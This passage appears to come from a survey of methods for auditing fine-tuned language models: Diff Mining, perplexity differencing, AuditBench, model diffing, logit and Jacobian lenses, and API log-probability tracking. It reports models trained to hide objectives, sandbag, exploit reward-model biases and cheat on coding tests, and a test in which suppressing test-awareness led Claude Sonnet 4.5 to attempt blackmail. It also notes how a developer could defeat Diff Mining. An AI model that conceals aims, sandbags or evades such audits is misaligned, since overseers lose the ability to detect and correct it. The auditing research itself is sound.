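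Counting across contexts matters because a meaningless token's logit can jump while the token stays extremely unlikely, as in the amplification example. Such a token can easily reach the top 100 in one context but is much less likely to do so in thousands. Kocher and colleagues report that simpler summaries, such as the mean or median difference, often gave noisy results or none. Log-probabilities work as well as logits for the count, because the two differ by a constant that doesn't affect the order of the tokens. Differences in plain probability would give a different order and favour common tokens, as in Wang and colleagues' search for safety tokens.

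The lists can reveal things that the training data would not. One model learnt a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". Another model had to keep the word "smile" secret in a guessing game. Its list included "selfies" and "photographs", which are related to the secret word but would not be correct guesses.

Kocher and colleagues see an advantage over amplification in that Diff Mining doesn't generate text. If fine-tuning promotes a token that remains very unlikely, an evaluator using amplification may need a multiple so large that the text becomes incoherent before the token appears. But a list of tokens gives an evaluator much less information than a passage does. The amplified texts described above included invented vote counts and trial results, which an evaluator could hardly piece together from separate words.

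### Sorting the tokens into topics

If a model has learnt several things, a single list mixes them together. The other way to summarise the differences is non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique for finding topics in collections of documents. The evaluator builds a matrix M with one row for each context and one column for each token, keeps only the largest positive differences in each row, and sets everything else to zero. The method then looks for two much smaller matrices whose product comes close to M:

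M ≈ C T

Each row of T is a topic, a set of weights on tokens, and each row of C records how strongly the topics appear in one context. No entry in either matrix can be negative, so topics can only add to one another. Tokens whose probabilities tend to rise in the same contexts end up in the same topic.

Kocher and colleagues tried this with five topics on a model that had learnt false facts about both baking and comments in computer code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding words such as "Script" and "Code", along with a stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents. The last two grouped word endings and words with the same pattern of spacing and capitals.

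The evaluator has to choose the number of topics, and in this case only two of the five corresponded to something the model had been taught. The researchers knew which two, but an auditor who didn't might spend time investigating the capital letters, though they would learn something about the format of the training data.

### Tokens from a model with 52 hidden biases

A harder test used a model from an auditing game, in which teams of researchers try to discover what a model is hiding. Its developers had taught it 52 false claims about what reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, prefer, and then trained it to conceal them. Some teams in the original game failed even after tens of hours of work. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on an open replication of the model, based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and found tokens related to at least a third of the claimed preferences.

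| Tokens | Rank | Bias the model had learnt |
|---|---|---|
| "Kotlin" | 5 | Reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
| "chocolate" | 8 | They prefer recipes that include chocolate, however unsuitable |
| "aluminum", "atomic", "iron" | 9, 11, 22 | They prefer answers that give an element's atomic number |
| "decimal" | 12 | They prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
| "math" | 24 | They prefer answers that reassure the user that maths can be difficult |

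An auditor who saw "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, on the list would know to test the model on Kotlin code, but would not know that the bias concerned nullable types, which let a variable hold no value, or that there was a bias at all. The same token might well rank highly if a developer had simply trained the model to write better Kotlin. "Atomic" next to the names of several elements is a stronger clue, while "math" is hardly a clue to anything in particular.

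Kocher and colleagues also had the list of biases when they matched tokens to them. An auditor would have to infer the biases from a list of tokens that also includes "1", "XYZ", "for" and "to". The result shows that the relevant words are on that list, but not how many of the biases an auditor would identify or how much time they would waste on the other tokens. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first pass, which seems about right, and acknowledge that it needs more testing in auditing games.

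The choice of text affects which biases appear. One bias was a preference for colour words in Spanish answers, and colours came up when the researchers switched to multilingual text, with "color" at the top of the list and "verde" and "rosa" further down. When they used school mathematics problems, "odds" came up, which matches a bias about how to write probabilities. An auditor who used only English web text could miss behaviours that depend on a particular context, but running the method on several collections of text takes little compute.

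### Perplexity differencing

A list of whole passages would be easier to interpret than a list of tokens. In May 2026, Abu Baker, Baroni and Wilhelm described a way to get one. The evaluator gives the fine-tuned model a prefill of three tokens, lets it continue with greedy decoding, and repeats this with other prefills. With greedy decoding, all the variety comes from the prefills. The evaluator then measures each completion's perplexity under the fine-tuned model and under a reference model, and ranks the completions by the difference:

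difference = perplexity_reference − perplexity_fine-tuned

The top-ranked completions are likely under the fine-tuned model but unlikely under the reference model. These invented figures illustrate the ranking for a model trained on the baking facts.

| Completion | Fine-tuned model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to bake cakes with frozen butter | 1.4 | 9.8 | 8.4 |
| The start of an ordinary news report | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
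| One sentence repeated many times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Greedy decoding often produces repetitive completions, but the ranking places them at the bottom because both models assign them high probability. With the ranking, evaluators can generate thousands of completions and read only the first few dozen.

The method requires less access than Diff Mining. The evaluator needs the fine-tuned model to return only the log-probability of the token chosen at each step. Under greedy decoding this is always the most likely token, so a top-k list with a single entry is enough if the model accepts prefills. The reference model has to score text the evaluator supplies, which any model with published weights can do. Diff Mining needs log-probabilities for nearly the whole vocabulary from both models, because a token like "cake" will be far down both models' rankings in the middle of an unrelated article.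 Kocher and colleagues suggest that an evaluator with only short lists could fill in missing values or sample the same context many times, but do not test this.

Abu Baker, Baroni and Wilhelm tried the method on 76 model organisms. On those from AuditBench, the mean detection rate was 0.73. Replacing the base model with an unrelated reference model gave nearly the same result, which is useful because a developer may not be willing to supply the base. It also changes what the ranking means. If a completion surprises an unrelated model as much as it surprises the base, then it is odd by any ordinary standard, and the evaluator can find it without isolating what fine-tuning changed. A quirk that the base model already had would rank just as highly. (Two unrelated models may also divide text into tokens differently, so the size of the difference means little, although the order may still be useful.)

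The method failed on models trained to sandbag (deliberately do badly on certain tests) and on models trained to assume the user's gender. One possible reason is that perplexity averages over all the tokens in a completion, so if one token in a hundred becomes 8 nats more surprising, perplexity rises by only about 8%. Sandbagging may change only the letter given as the answer to a multiple-choice question, and an assumption about gender may change only one pronoun or item of clothing. The prefill would also have to lead to a test question or a request for advice. By contrast, false facts about baking affect whole paragraphs, and a model trained on thousands of documents about them may start writing about baking with little prompting.

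### AuditBench

AuditBench is a set of 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built to compare auditing tools. The main models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional model called PRISM-4. The 14 hidden behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

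The researchers trained each behaviour into four models, because the training method can make a behaviour easier or harder to find. Two models learnt from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learnt from 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. The researchers then provoked the models into confessing and trained them not to. One version of this training used confessions rewritten to reveal nothing. The other used a method called KTO and also included the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

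An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of them was correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, raw-text completion with openings written by a second model. Two other black-box tools "scaffolded" in this way came next, with success rates of 53.2% for having the target write the user's side of a conversation and 51.6% for prefilling. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text completion, it never used the tool.

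In one case, the tool that makes a model write a user's message helped the agent discover that the model was kind only to Anthropic researchers. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confession, but it rarely did so with ordinary chat.

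Perplexity differencing similarly has the target continue many varied openings, but uses log-probabilities to choose which results to read. Its 0.73 is not directly comparable with the agent's 58.0%, because the first figure comes from ranking completions and the second from an agent's guesses after a conversation. Some of the method's success probably comes from the openings, since they helped the agent a great deal without any log-probabilities.

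Success rates on AuditBench also vary widely with how the models were trained. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with KTO. Raw-text completion with a second model reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent do worse. An auditing method could therefore have a good average but fail on the models that most resemble one that hides its behaviour well.

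### Comparing models from their text alone

Evaluators can also compare two models without log-probabilities. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave both models 1,000 prompts from real users and had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers. They grouped similar differences, turned each group into a one-sentence hypothesis, and checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. This did about as well as a more elaborate method that passed the answers through a sparse autoencoder, and its hypotheses were easier to use. For example, it would report that a model "uses tables" where the autoencoder method would report that the model uses more vertical bars and hyphens.

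For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the simple method produced the hypothesis that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but it correctly identified the model whenever it applied. The method also found that fine-tuning had shortened the average answer from 496 tokens to 68. It found undocumented formatting changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

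A fixed set of prompts can miss any behaviour it doesn't provoke. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore built "diffing agents", which write their own prompts, send them to both models and follow up on any differences. Each agent has ten turns and can request up to five samples of each answer. It is instructed to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. When comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, the agents found that 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when refusing requests about weapons, while 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm.

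The team also tested the agents on differences it had planted, such as answers about 10% longer than usual or a different style of indentation in code. Agents that could see both models nearly always did better than agents that could see only one, which makes sense because an answer that is 10% too long doesn't look too long without a normal one to compare it with. The agents were better at identifying what had changed than at working out which prompts triggered the change.

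Both text-only approaches failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman, a behaviour that was almost entirely absent from the text they compared. Kempf and colleagues asked the model what to wear to a wedding and confirmed that it had learnt the assumption. But they judged only 57 of their 1,000 prompts likely to bring it out. They sampled 200 answers to each of the 57 from both the fine-tuned model and its base. Fewer than 7% made the assumption, and the fine-tuned model did not make it significantly more often than the base. A further test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

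Google DeepMind's team blames the model organism, because fine-tuning had also made its answers shorter and plainer and stopped it from mentioning that it was an AI when users raised dangerous situations. The agents reported these differences, which were real and much easier to see than the intended one. The team suspects that many model organisms are slightly damaged in this way. The two explanations can both be true, since an agent still didn't think of the wedding even though it could write any prompt.

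Log-probabilities ought to help with a behaviour this faint, because they can show a shift that rarely changes the chosen word. Kempf and colleagues did try a method based on them, although the examples they published come from the two Gemini versions and not from this model. They had one model write answers, ran both models over the text, and gave each position a score:

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

Here KL is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, estimated from the top 20 log-probabilities. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of those distributions, which measure how uncertain each model is. Dividing by the entropies favours positions where both models are confident but disagree. The researchers then sampled 20 short continuations from each model at the highest-scoring positions.

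The disagreements were real but mostly about formatting. At one position, one model began an equation with two dollar signs in all 20 continuations and the other with a single dollar sign. Such a position scores very highly because each model is certain of a different token. Kempf and colleagues conclude that methods working token by token may struggle to produce high-level descriptions of behaviour. That seems too broad, since counting tokens can reveal a love of cats, but it is a fair warning about selecting single positions by the size of the divergence. An evaluator could compare the log-odds of "dress" and "suit" on the wedding question with one query to each model, but thinking of that question is harder than running the comparison.

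### Narrow training and unrealistically strong traces

Most of the evidence for Diff Mining and perplexity differencing comes from models fine-tuned on one subject or to have one planted behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) argues that such models are unrealistically easy to audit. It introduced the Activation Difference Lens, the white-box method that compares the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated text. The researchers applied it to 33 model organisms and gave the results to an agent, which identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases after asking the models five questions. An agent without those results did so in 39% of cases, even with fifty questions.

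Minder and colleagues treat this success as a problem. When they applied the method to models broadly trained to follow instructions, they found little or no trace of that training. They also compared a narrowly trained chat model with its original pretrained version, so that the difference included all of the chat training. The method still revealed the narrow subject, and the agent did about as well as before. Training on 40,000 documents about one set of false facts had evidently marked the model more clearly than all of its chat training.

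They suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, they took the direction in which the hidden states had shifted and restored the base model's value along it, leaving everything else as it was. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training documents less well. Two of the three also predicted ordinary text better, which is what one would expect if the shift were a bias that helped only on the narrow data. (The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much that replacing any part of its hidden states did some damage.)

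Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. The effect was clear with one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably name the subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of unrelated text reduced the trace to the level of the base model, but the model also believed the false facts less, which may explain part of the drop.

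The most direct reply is Kocher and colleagues' test on diluted training, which used versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the baking facts with up to two ordinary documents for each one about baking. At every ratio, including those at which Minder and colleagues' own agents had failed, Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and an agent that saw those tokens described the training more accurately. A method that needs only logits can therefore still detect the trace of fine-tuning in diluted models where the white-box method fails.

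However, the comparison covers only one subject and one base model, Qwen3 1.7B, in which Minder and colleagues had found that relevant tokens never disappeared completely. A test on Llama 3.2 1B would have been harder. Kocher and colleagues also converted hidden states to tokens with the model's output layer, a version of the Activation Difference Lens that Minder and colleagues had reported to be weaker than their alternative, Patchscope. Even at the heaviest dilution, a third of the training documents were about baking, whereas a developer's data might contain an unwanted behaviour in only one example out of thousands.

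Dilution also created false leads. As the share of ordinary web text grew, Diff Mining brought up more pornographic and vulgar tokens. Kocher and colleagues think the web text may have contained such language, or that further training on it partly undid the base model's earlier suppression of these words. An auditor who saw only the list could reasonably conclude that something had gone badly wrong.

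Diff Mining does detect some kinds of broad training. When applied to a Llama 70B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it returned "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay", which describe the model's new style quite well. But that style was not hidden, and if the same training had also introduced a subtle loyalty or a habit of cheating on tests, tokens like "Hmm" could have pushed the tokens related to that behaviour off the list.

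The concealment training used in AuditBench and the model with 52 biases does not answer the objection, because it taught the models only not to confess in their answers. It did not penalise them for diverging from the base model's predictions on random web text, so "Kotlin" could stay near the top of the list. A developer who wanted to defeat Diff Mining could add a penalty for divergence on ordinary text, much as Qi and colleagues' constraint limits changes to a model's predictions for the first few tokens. If the penalty worked, Diff Mining would find few tokens that revealed the fine-tuning.

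Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which bad behaviour emerges more diffusely. They recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which will resemble future systems. Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team suggests using comparison tools while building a model organism, to make it behave as much like its base as possible apart from the planted behaviour. That would remove the side effects that distracted the agents on the Gemma model, and probably also some of the traces that make other models easy to audit.

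Even with better model organisms, an evaluator would still have to choose which earlier model to use as the base for comparison. For a behaviour planted in one round of fine-tuning, the obvious choice is the model from just before that round. A harmful aim that developed gradually throughout training might have no such starting point. The evaluator would then have to compare the finished model with its pretrained version, and most of the difference would come from ordinary training to make it an assistant.

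## The logit lens: reading predictions from intermediate layers

The logit lens converts activations from partway through the network into token scores, and it needs no earlier model for comparison. The scores sometimes reveal a word that the model has learnt never to write. Researchers have tested the method mostly on models with a planted secret. It helps there, but often less than simple attacks that use only text. A refinement published in July 2026 reads more layers and has found signs of hidden aims that the original method missed.

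### The readout at each layer

At every token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own result to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the output matrix W to get the logits. The logit lens applies the same two steps to hₗ, the vector as it stands after layer l:

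lens scores at layer l = W norm(hₗ)

After a softmax, the scores at the last layer are the model's next-token probabilities. At an earlier layer, they are the probabilities the model would give if it skipped the remaining layers.

The blogger nostalgebraist described the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), after noticing that GPT-2's intermediate distributions made intuitive sense even though training scores only the final prediction. The method works as well as it does largely because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the vector in the later layers is already close to its final form.

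### Why early layers need a correction

Earlier layers may represent a word along a different direction from the one the output matrix uses for that word. Suppose a model's residual stream has only two entries, and the output matrix computes the logit for "gold" from the first and the logit for "the" from the second. If layer 10 stores "gold" in the second entry and layer 20 moves it to the first, the logit lens at layer 10 will show "the".

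In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues call this problem representational drift. They found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for some open models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On a sample text, it showed nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer while the model itself stays fixed:

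tuned lens scores at layer l = W norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training adjusts the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens.

However, the tuned lens is trained to predict what the model will write, while an auditor wants to see what the model computes but does not write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compares the two lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. The logit lens showed meaningless fragments at first, then "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network and ranked "Mars" lower. In the first third of the network, its advantage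 over the logit lens came almost entirely from bₗ, which is the same for every input. If a model were hiding a word, a tuned lens would presumably tend to show the next word of the cover story instead.

### Models trained to keep a word secret

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tests the logit lens on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that play a game based on Taboo. Each version gives hints about its own secret word but never writes it. The word does not appear in the prompt or the training conversations, so the model must infer it from the hints it learns to give. The user in those conversations never guesses correctly, and the model learns to reject every guess, including a correct one.

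In the version that hides "smile", the lens gave that word a high probability between about layers 30 and 37 while the model wrote its hints. The peaks often came at ordinary tokens such as "a", "the" or a quotation mark. The researchers therefore averaged the lens probabilities at layer 32 over the whole response, discarded every token the model had written, and ranked the rest.

They compared this with several text-only methods. One prefilled the answer with phrases such as "My secret word is", either in an empty conversation or after three turns of the game. Another showed the hints to a second model, Gemma 3 12B, and asked it to guess. Most of the methods used ten prompts for each version.

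| Method | Versions with at least one correct guess | Versions where the commonest guess was correct | Correct guesses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prefill, empty conversation | 15% | 0% | 2% |
| Prefill after three turns | 70% | 60% | 57.5% |
| Second model guesses from hints | 95% | 80% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 25% | 16.5% |
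| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 20% | 35% |

The lens's best result, 75%, was scored with five guesses per prompt, so an auditor might have up to fifty candidate words to check. With one guess per prompt, as the text-only methods had, the lens found the word in 7 of the 20 versions, while the second model found it in 19. Cywiński and colleagues conclude that methods based on the model's internals can reliably extract the secret. That conclusion is too strong for the lens, because its top token was right about one time in six.

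They have a better argument for discounting the second model's success. The whole purpose of these models is to give good hints, which a model with a hidden objective would have no reason to provide. But the game also favours the lens. The researchers knew that each secret was a single token that the model would never write, and they chose layer 32 because the secret word often appeared there. An auditor who didn't know the secret would have to choose a layer in some other way, perhaps by practising on models like these.

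### Secrets about the user and in the prompt

A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025), added two kinds of secret that are harder to guess from a model's answers. Versions of Gemma 2 9B learnt to give advice suited to a man or a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. Text-only comparisons and perplexity differencing worked poorly on models of this kind. A version of Llama 3.3 70B learnt to follow a Base64-encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing the instruction.

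The researchers mixed ten unrelated conversations into the training data for every one that taught the gender or the secret word. An earlier draft omitted this step, which made the white-box methods unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. Minder and colleagues had warned of a similar problem with narrow fine-tuning.

A small auditor model read one exchange with each model and tried to guess the secret, with or without a list of tokens from the lens. On ordinary requests, the tokens improved its guesses in most settings. Tokens from the original model, before it had learnt the secret, did not help except in the Base64 case, where that model could already decode some of the text. The useful tokens therefore came from the fine-tuning and were not just words suggested by the request.

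The lens worked less well when the prompt asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has inferred the user's gender should therefore apply the lens while the model is recommending clothes rather than while it is answering a direct question about gender.

Prefilling was much more effective on these direct questions. The auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and Base64 models when it used an opening such as "My secret is:" or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. Nearly every method failed on the Taboo models, because training had strongly suppressed the secret word. Prefilling worked noticeably better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

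Cywiński and colleagues used only the text the model generated after each prefill. With output log-probabilities, an evaluator could also see whether the secret was the second or third most likely word after "My secret is:". That might help with secrets the model nearly reveals, but less with the Taboo word, because training had lowered its probability in the output. An intermediate layer can still give such a word a high score because later layers have not yet suppressed it.

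### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues correct for representational drift without training the lens to predict the output. They measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer l affects the final vector at the same position and at all later ones. The table of these effects is a Jacobian matrix, and they average it over positions and over a thousand short texts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t), for all t′ ≥ t

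Jacobian lens scores at layer l = W norm(Jₗhₗ)

Here t is the position of the small change and t′ is a position where it has an effect. The ordinary logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves hₗ unchanged. Because the average includes later positions, a high score means the activation generally makes the model more likely to write that token at some point, not necessarily next.

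On the Mars question, the Jacobian lens showed "color" in layers where the logit lens gave only fragments, and then "Mars" and "red". The researchers also assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate concept the model should compute. The Jacobian lens recovered more of these concepts than the other two methods on every set, though it only narrowly beat the logit lens on two. The first third of the network remained mostly unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice because it shows much of the same content in the later layers.

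### Hidden aims and recognition of tests

The Jacobian lens had its clearest advantage over the logit lens on the original model from the auditing game described earlier, which had learnt to exploit supposed biases in reward models and hide this. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens at the start of the model's answers to ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". The words "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 tokens in the middle layers. They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither word at the same positions.

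This complements what Diff Mining found in an open replication of the model, where "Kotlin" and "chocolate" pointed to particular biases. The words "reward" and "bias" point to what those biases have in common. However, the researchers already knew the objective, so they knew which two words to count. Most of the tokens on the list were ones like "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and an auditor without a comparison model might not think "bias" more significant than the rest.

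Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The first three words do not necessarily mean that the model intended blackmail, since it would also have to recognise the opportunity to reject it. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs.

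The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words from the residual stream. With these removed, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This fits the earlier experiment in Sonnet 4.5's system card, which suppressed sparse autoencoder features instead. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, reasoning that blackmail was wrong, so recognising a test was not the only reason for its good behaviour.

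### Interpreting a list of tokens

The same word can appear on the list for different reasons, so an auditor has to read the transcript to interpret it. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, the lens showed "fake" because the model had recognised them as false. The lens also showed "fake" when Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and began its own deception by deciding to plant one.

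Many concepts also take more than one token to write. In the email scenario, the Jacobian lens could show "blackmail" only as "black", and in another test "photosynthesis" appeared as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that covers about 12,700 whole words by recording the model's activations just before each word would naturally appear. It recovered concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, whereas the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer concepts. But an auditor has to choose the words in advance, and the extension sometimes jumps to the model's final answer, as the tuned lens does.

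The lens may also show words that do not influence the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learnt to cheat on coding tasks, first through training on documents about cheating and then through reinforcement learning. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". These words were already common after the document training, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. At that stage, they may have reflected the content of the documents as much as how the model was disposed to behave.

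To test whether a model uses a direction, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for one concept with that for another and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. It did in 42 of 48 cases involving facts about countries but in none involving relations between numbers, though in the number cases the correct new answer often appeared further down the model's ranking. On questions with an intermediate step like Mars, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's. An auditor who finds a suspicious word with the logit lens therefore has weaker grounds for thinking that the model uses the associated direction than one who finds it with the Jacobian lens.

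A model can also act on information that the lens does not show. Sonnet 4.5 continued a past-tense passage in the past tense, but "past" did not appear in the readout unless the researchers asked when the events took place. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could become similarly automatic after enough training. A readout with no suspicious tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim.

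### The boundary with grey-box access

The logit lens is a white-box method because its input is a hidden state, though its output looks like the logits that a grey-box evaluator might receive. Many different intermediate vectors could lead to the same final logits, so even an evaluator with full log-probabilities cannot work out what the lens would show at layer 32.

A provider could run the lens itself and return only words. Gurnee and colleagues tested a similar setup with an automated auditor, which chose positions in a transcript and received the top 25 tokens from a single layer. The auditor judged 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was computing in six transcripts. On four of them, it did about as well as an auditor that received written descriptions of the activations from a tool that needs much more compute.

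The logit lens did worse on the other two. In one, the model had unexpectedly replied in Russian to a message in English. The other tool had reported that, at early positions, the model already took the user to be Russian, but the lens showed nothing specifically Russian there. However, the researchers had used the other tool's findings to decide which answers were correct, so the comparison favours that tool, and the lens may have lost some points where the tool was wrong.

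A provider would need little compute to offer these readouts. It would compute Jₗ once for each layer, and each readout would then take little more than a matrix multiplication. The auditor would need to choose the layers and positions, and would benefit from the same readouts for a comparison model. The auditor still could not perform most interventions. For example, it could see "fake" on a list but could not remove it and observe how the model's behavior changed, unless the provider also offered that.

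The auditor would also have to trust the list, because a provider could remove embarrassing words before returning it. An auditor with access to the model's ordinary log-probabilities could check the last layer, where the logit lens should match them. To test the other layers, the auditor could tell the model to think about a topic of their choosing and see whether related words appear in the list. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the Jacobian lens's list in several layers. A provider that filtered out only words like "blackmail" would still pass such a test.

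## Detecting silent changes in commercial models from one token's log-probabilities

A safety evaluation applies only to the model tested. The provider of a commercial model can later fine-tune it, compress it or give it a new system prompt while selling it under the same name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) proposes logprob tracking, a cheap way to notice such changes. The method repeatedly sends a one-letter prompt and checks whether the log-probabilities of the reply's first token have shifted. It requires only top-k log-probabilities, and it needs no reference model because it compares a model with its own past. It detects very small changes but gives no information about what changed.

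### Why identical requests return different log-probabilities

An auditor cannot just check whether today's log-probabilities equal yesterday's, because an unchanged model returns slightly different values each time. The differences come from rounding, not from random sampling, which happens after the model computes the log-probabilities. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. With three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each step rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

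The order of addition varies because providers process many users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic, divide up a sum differently depending on the batch size, and the small discrepancies carry over from layer to layer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the computation can be fully deterministic and still look random to a user, who doesn't control the other requests in the batch. Successive requests may also go to different GPUs.

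*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured this noise by running the same prompts alongside different sets of other requests. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The pattern was similar across four models and several types of GPU. However, a rare token's log-probability can still vary as much as a common one's, or more, because the same change in probability has a larger effect on the logarithm of a small number. A rise of 0.001 changes the logarithm of 0.01 by about 0.1, but changes the logarithm of 0.5 by only 0.002.

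### The test

Chauvin and colleagues treat each returned log-probability as a random draw and compare averages. The auditor sends the prompt "x", requests one token of output with its top-k log-probabilities, and repeats this N times. In a later period, the auditor does the same again. The lists do not always contain the same tokens. When a token is missing from a list, the auditor fills in the lowest log-probability on that list, because the missing token cannot be more likely than that. The test statistic is the average change per token:

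S = (1/n) Σᵢ | āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after) |

Here āᵢ is the average log-probability of token i over one period, and n is the number of different tokens across all the lists. In this invented example, the API returns only the top two tokens, and the auditor makes four requests in each period. Brackets mark the values the auditor filled in.

| Request | "It" | "Hello" | "You" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, 1 | −0.50 | −1.30 | (−1.30) |
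| Before, 2 | −0.52 | −1.27 | (−1.27) |
| Before, 3 | −0.49 | −1.31 | (−1.31) |
| Before, 4 | −0.53 | −1.28 | (−1.28) |
| **Average before** | −0.51 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| After, 1 | −0.61 | (−1.20) | −1.20 |
| After, 2 | −0.59 | (−1.22) | −1.22 |
| After, 3 | −0.62 | (−1.19) | −1.19 |
| After, 4 | −0.58 | (−1.23) | −1.23 |
| **Average after** | −0.60 | −1.21 | −1.21 |

S = (0.09 + 0.08 + 0.08) / 3 ≈ 0.083

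A permutation test shows whether noise alone could plausibly produce a value this large. The auditor pools the eight requests, splits them at random into two groups of four, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the observed value. There are 70 ways to choose four requests from eight, and only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 0.083, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. An auditor who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms would conclude that the API had changed.

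The filled-in values make the test conservative. In the example, "It" and "You" together hold about 85% of the probability in the second period, which leaves at most 15% for "Hello". The log-probability of "Hello" must therefore have fallen by at least 0.59, yet the filled-in values make it appear to have risen slightly. Longer top-k lists reduce this problem.

### TinyChange

To measure how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered variants of a model. They applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 variants. Some variants were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others had random noise added to their weights, or some of their weights set to zero. The researchers mixed the test prompts with other users' prompts to reproduce the noise from batching.

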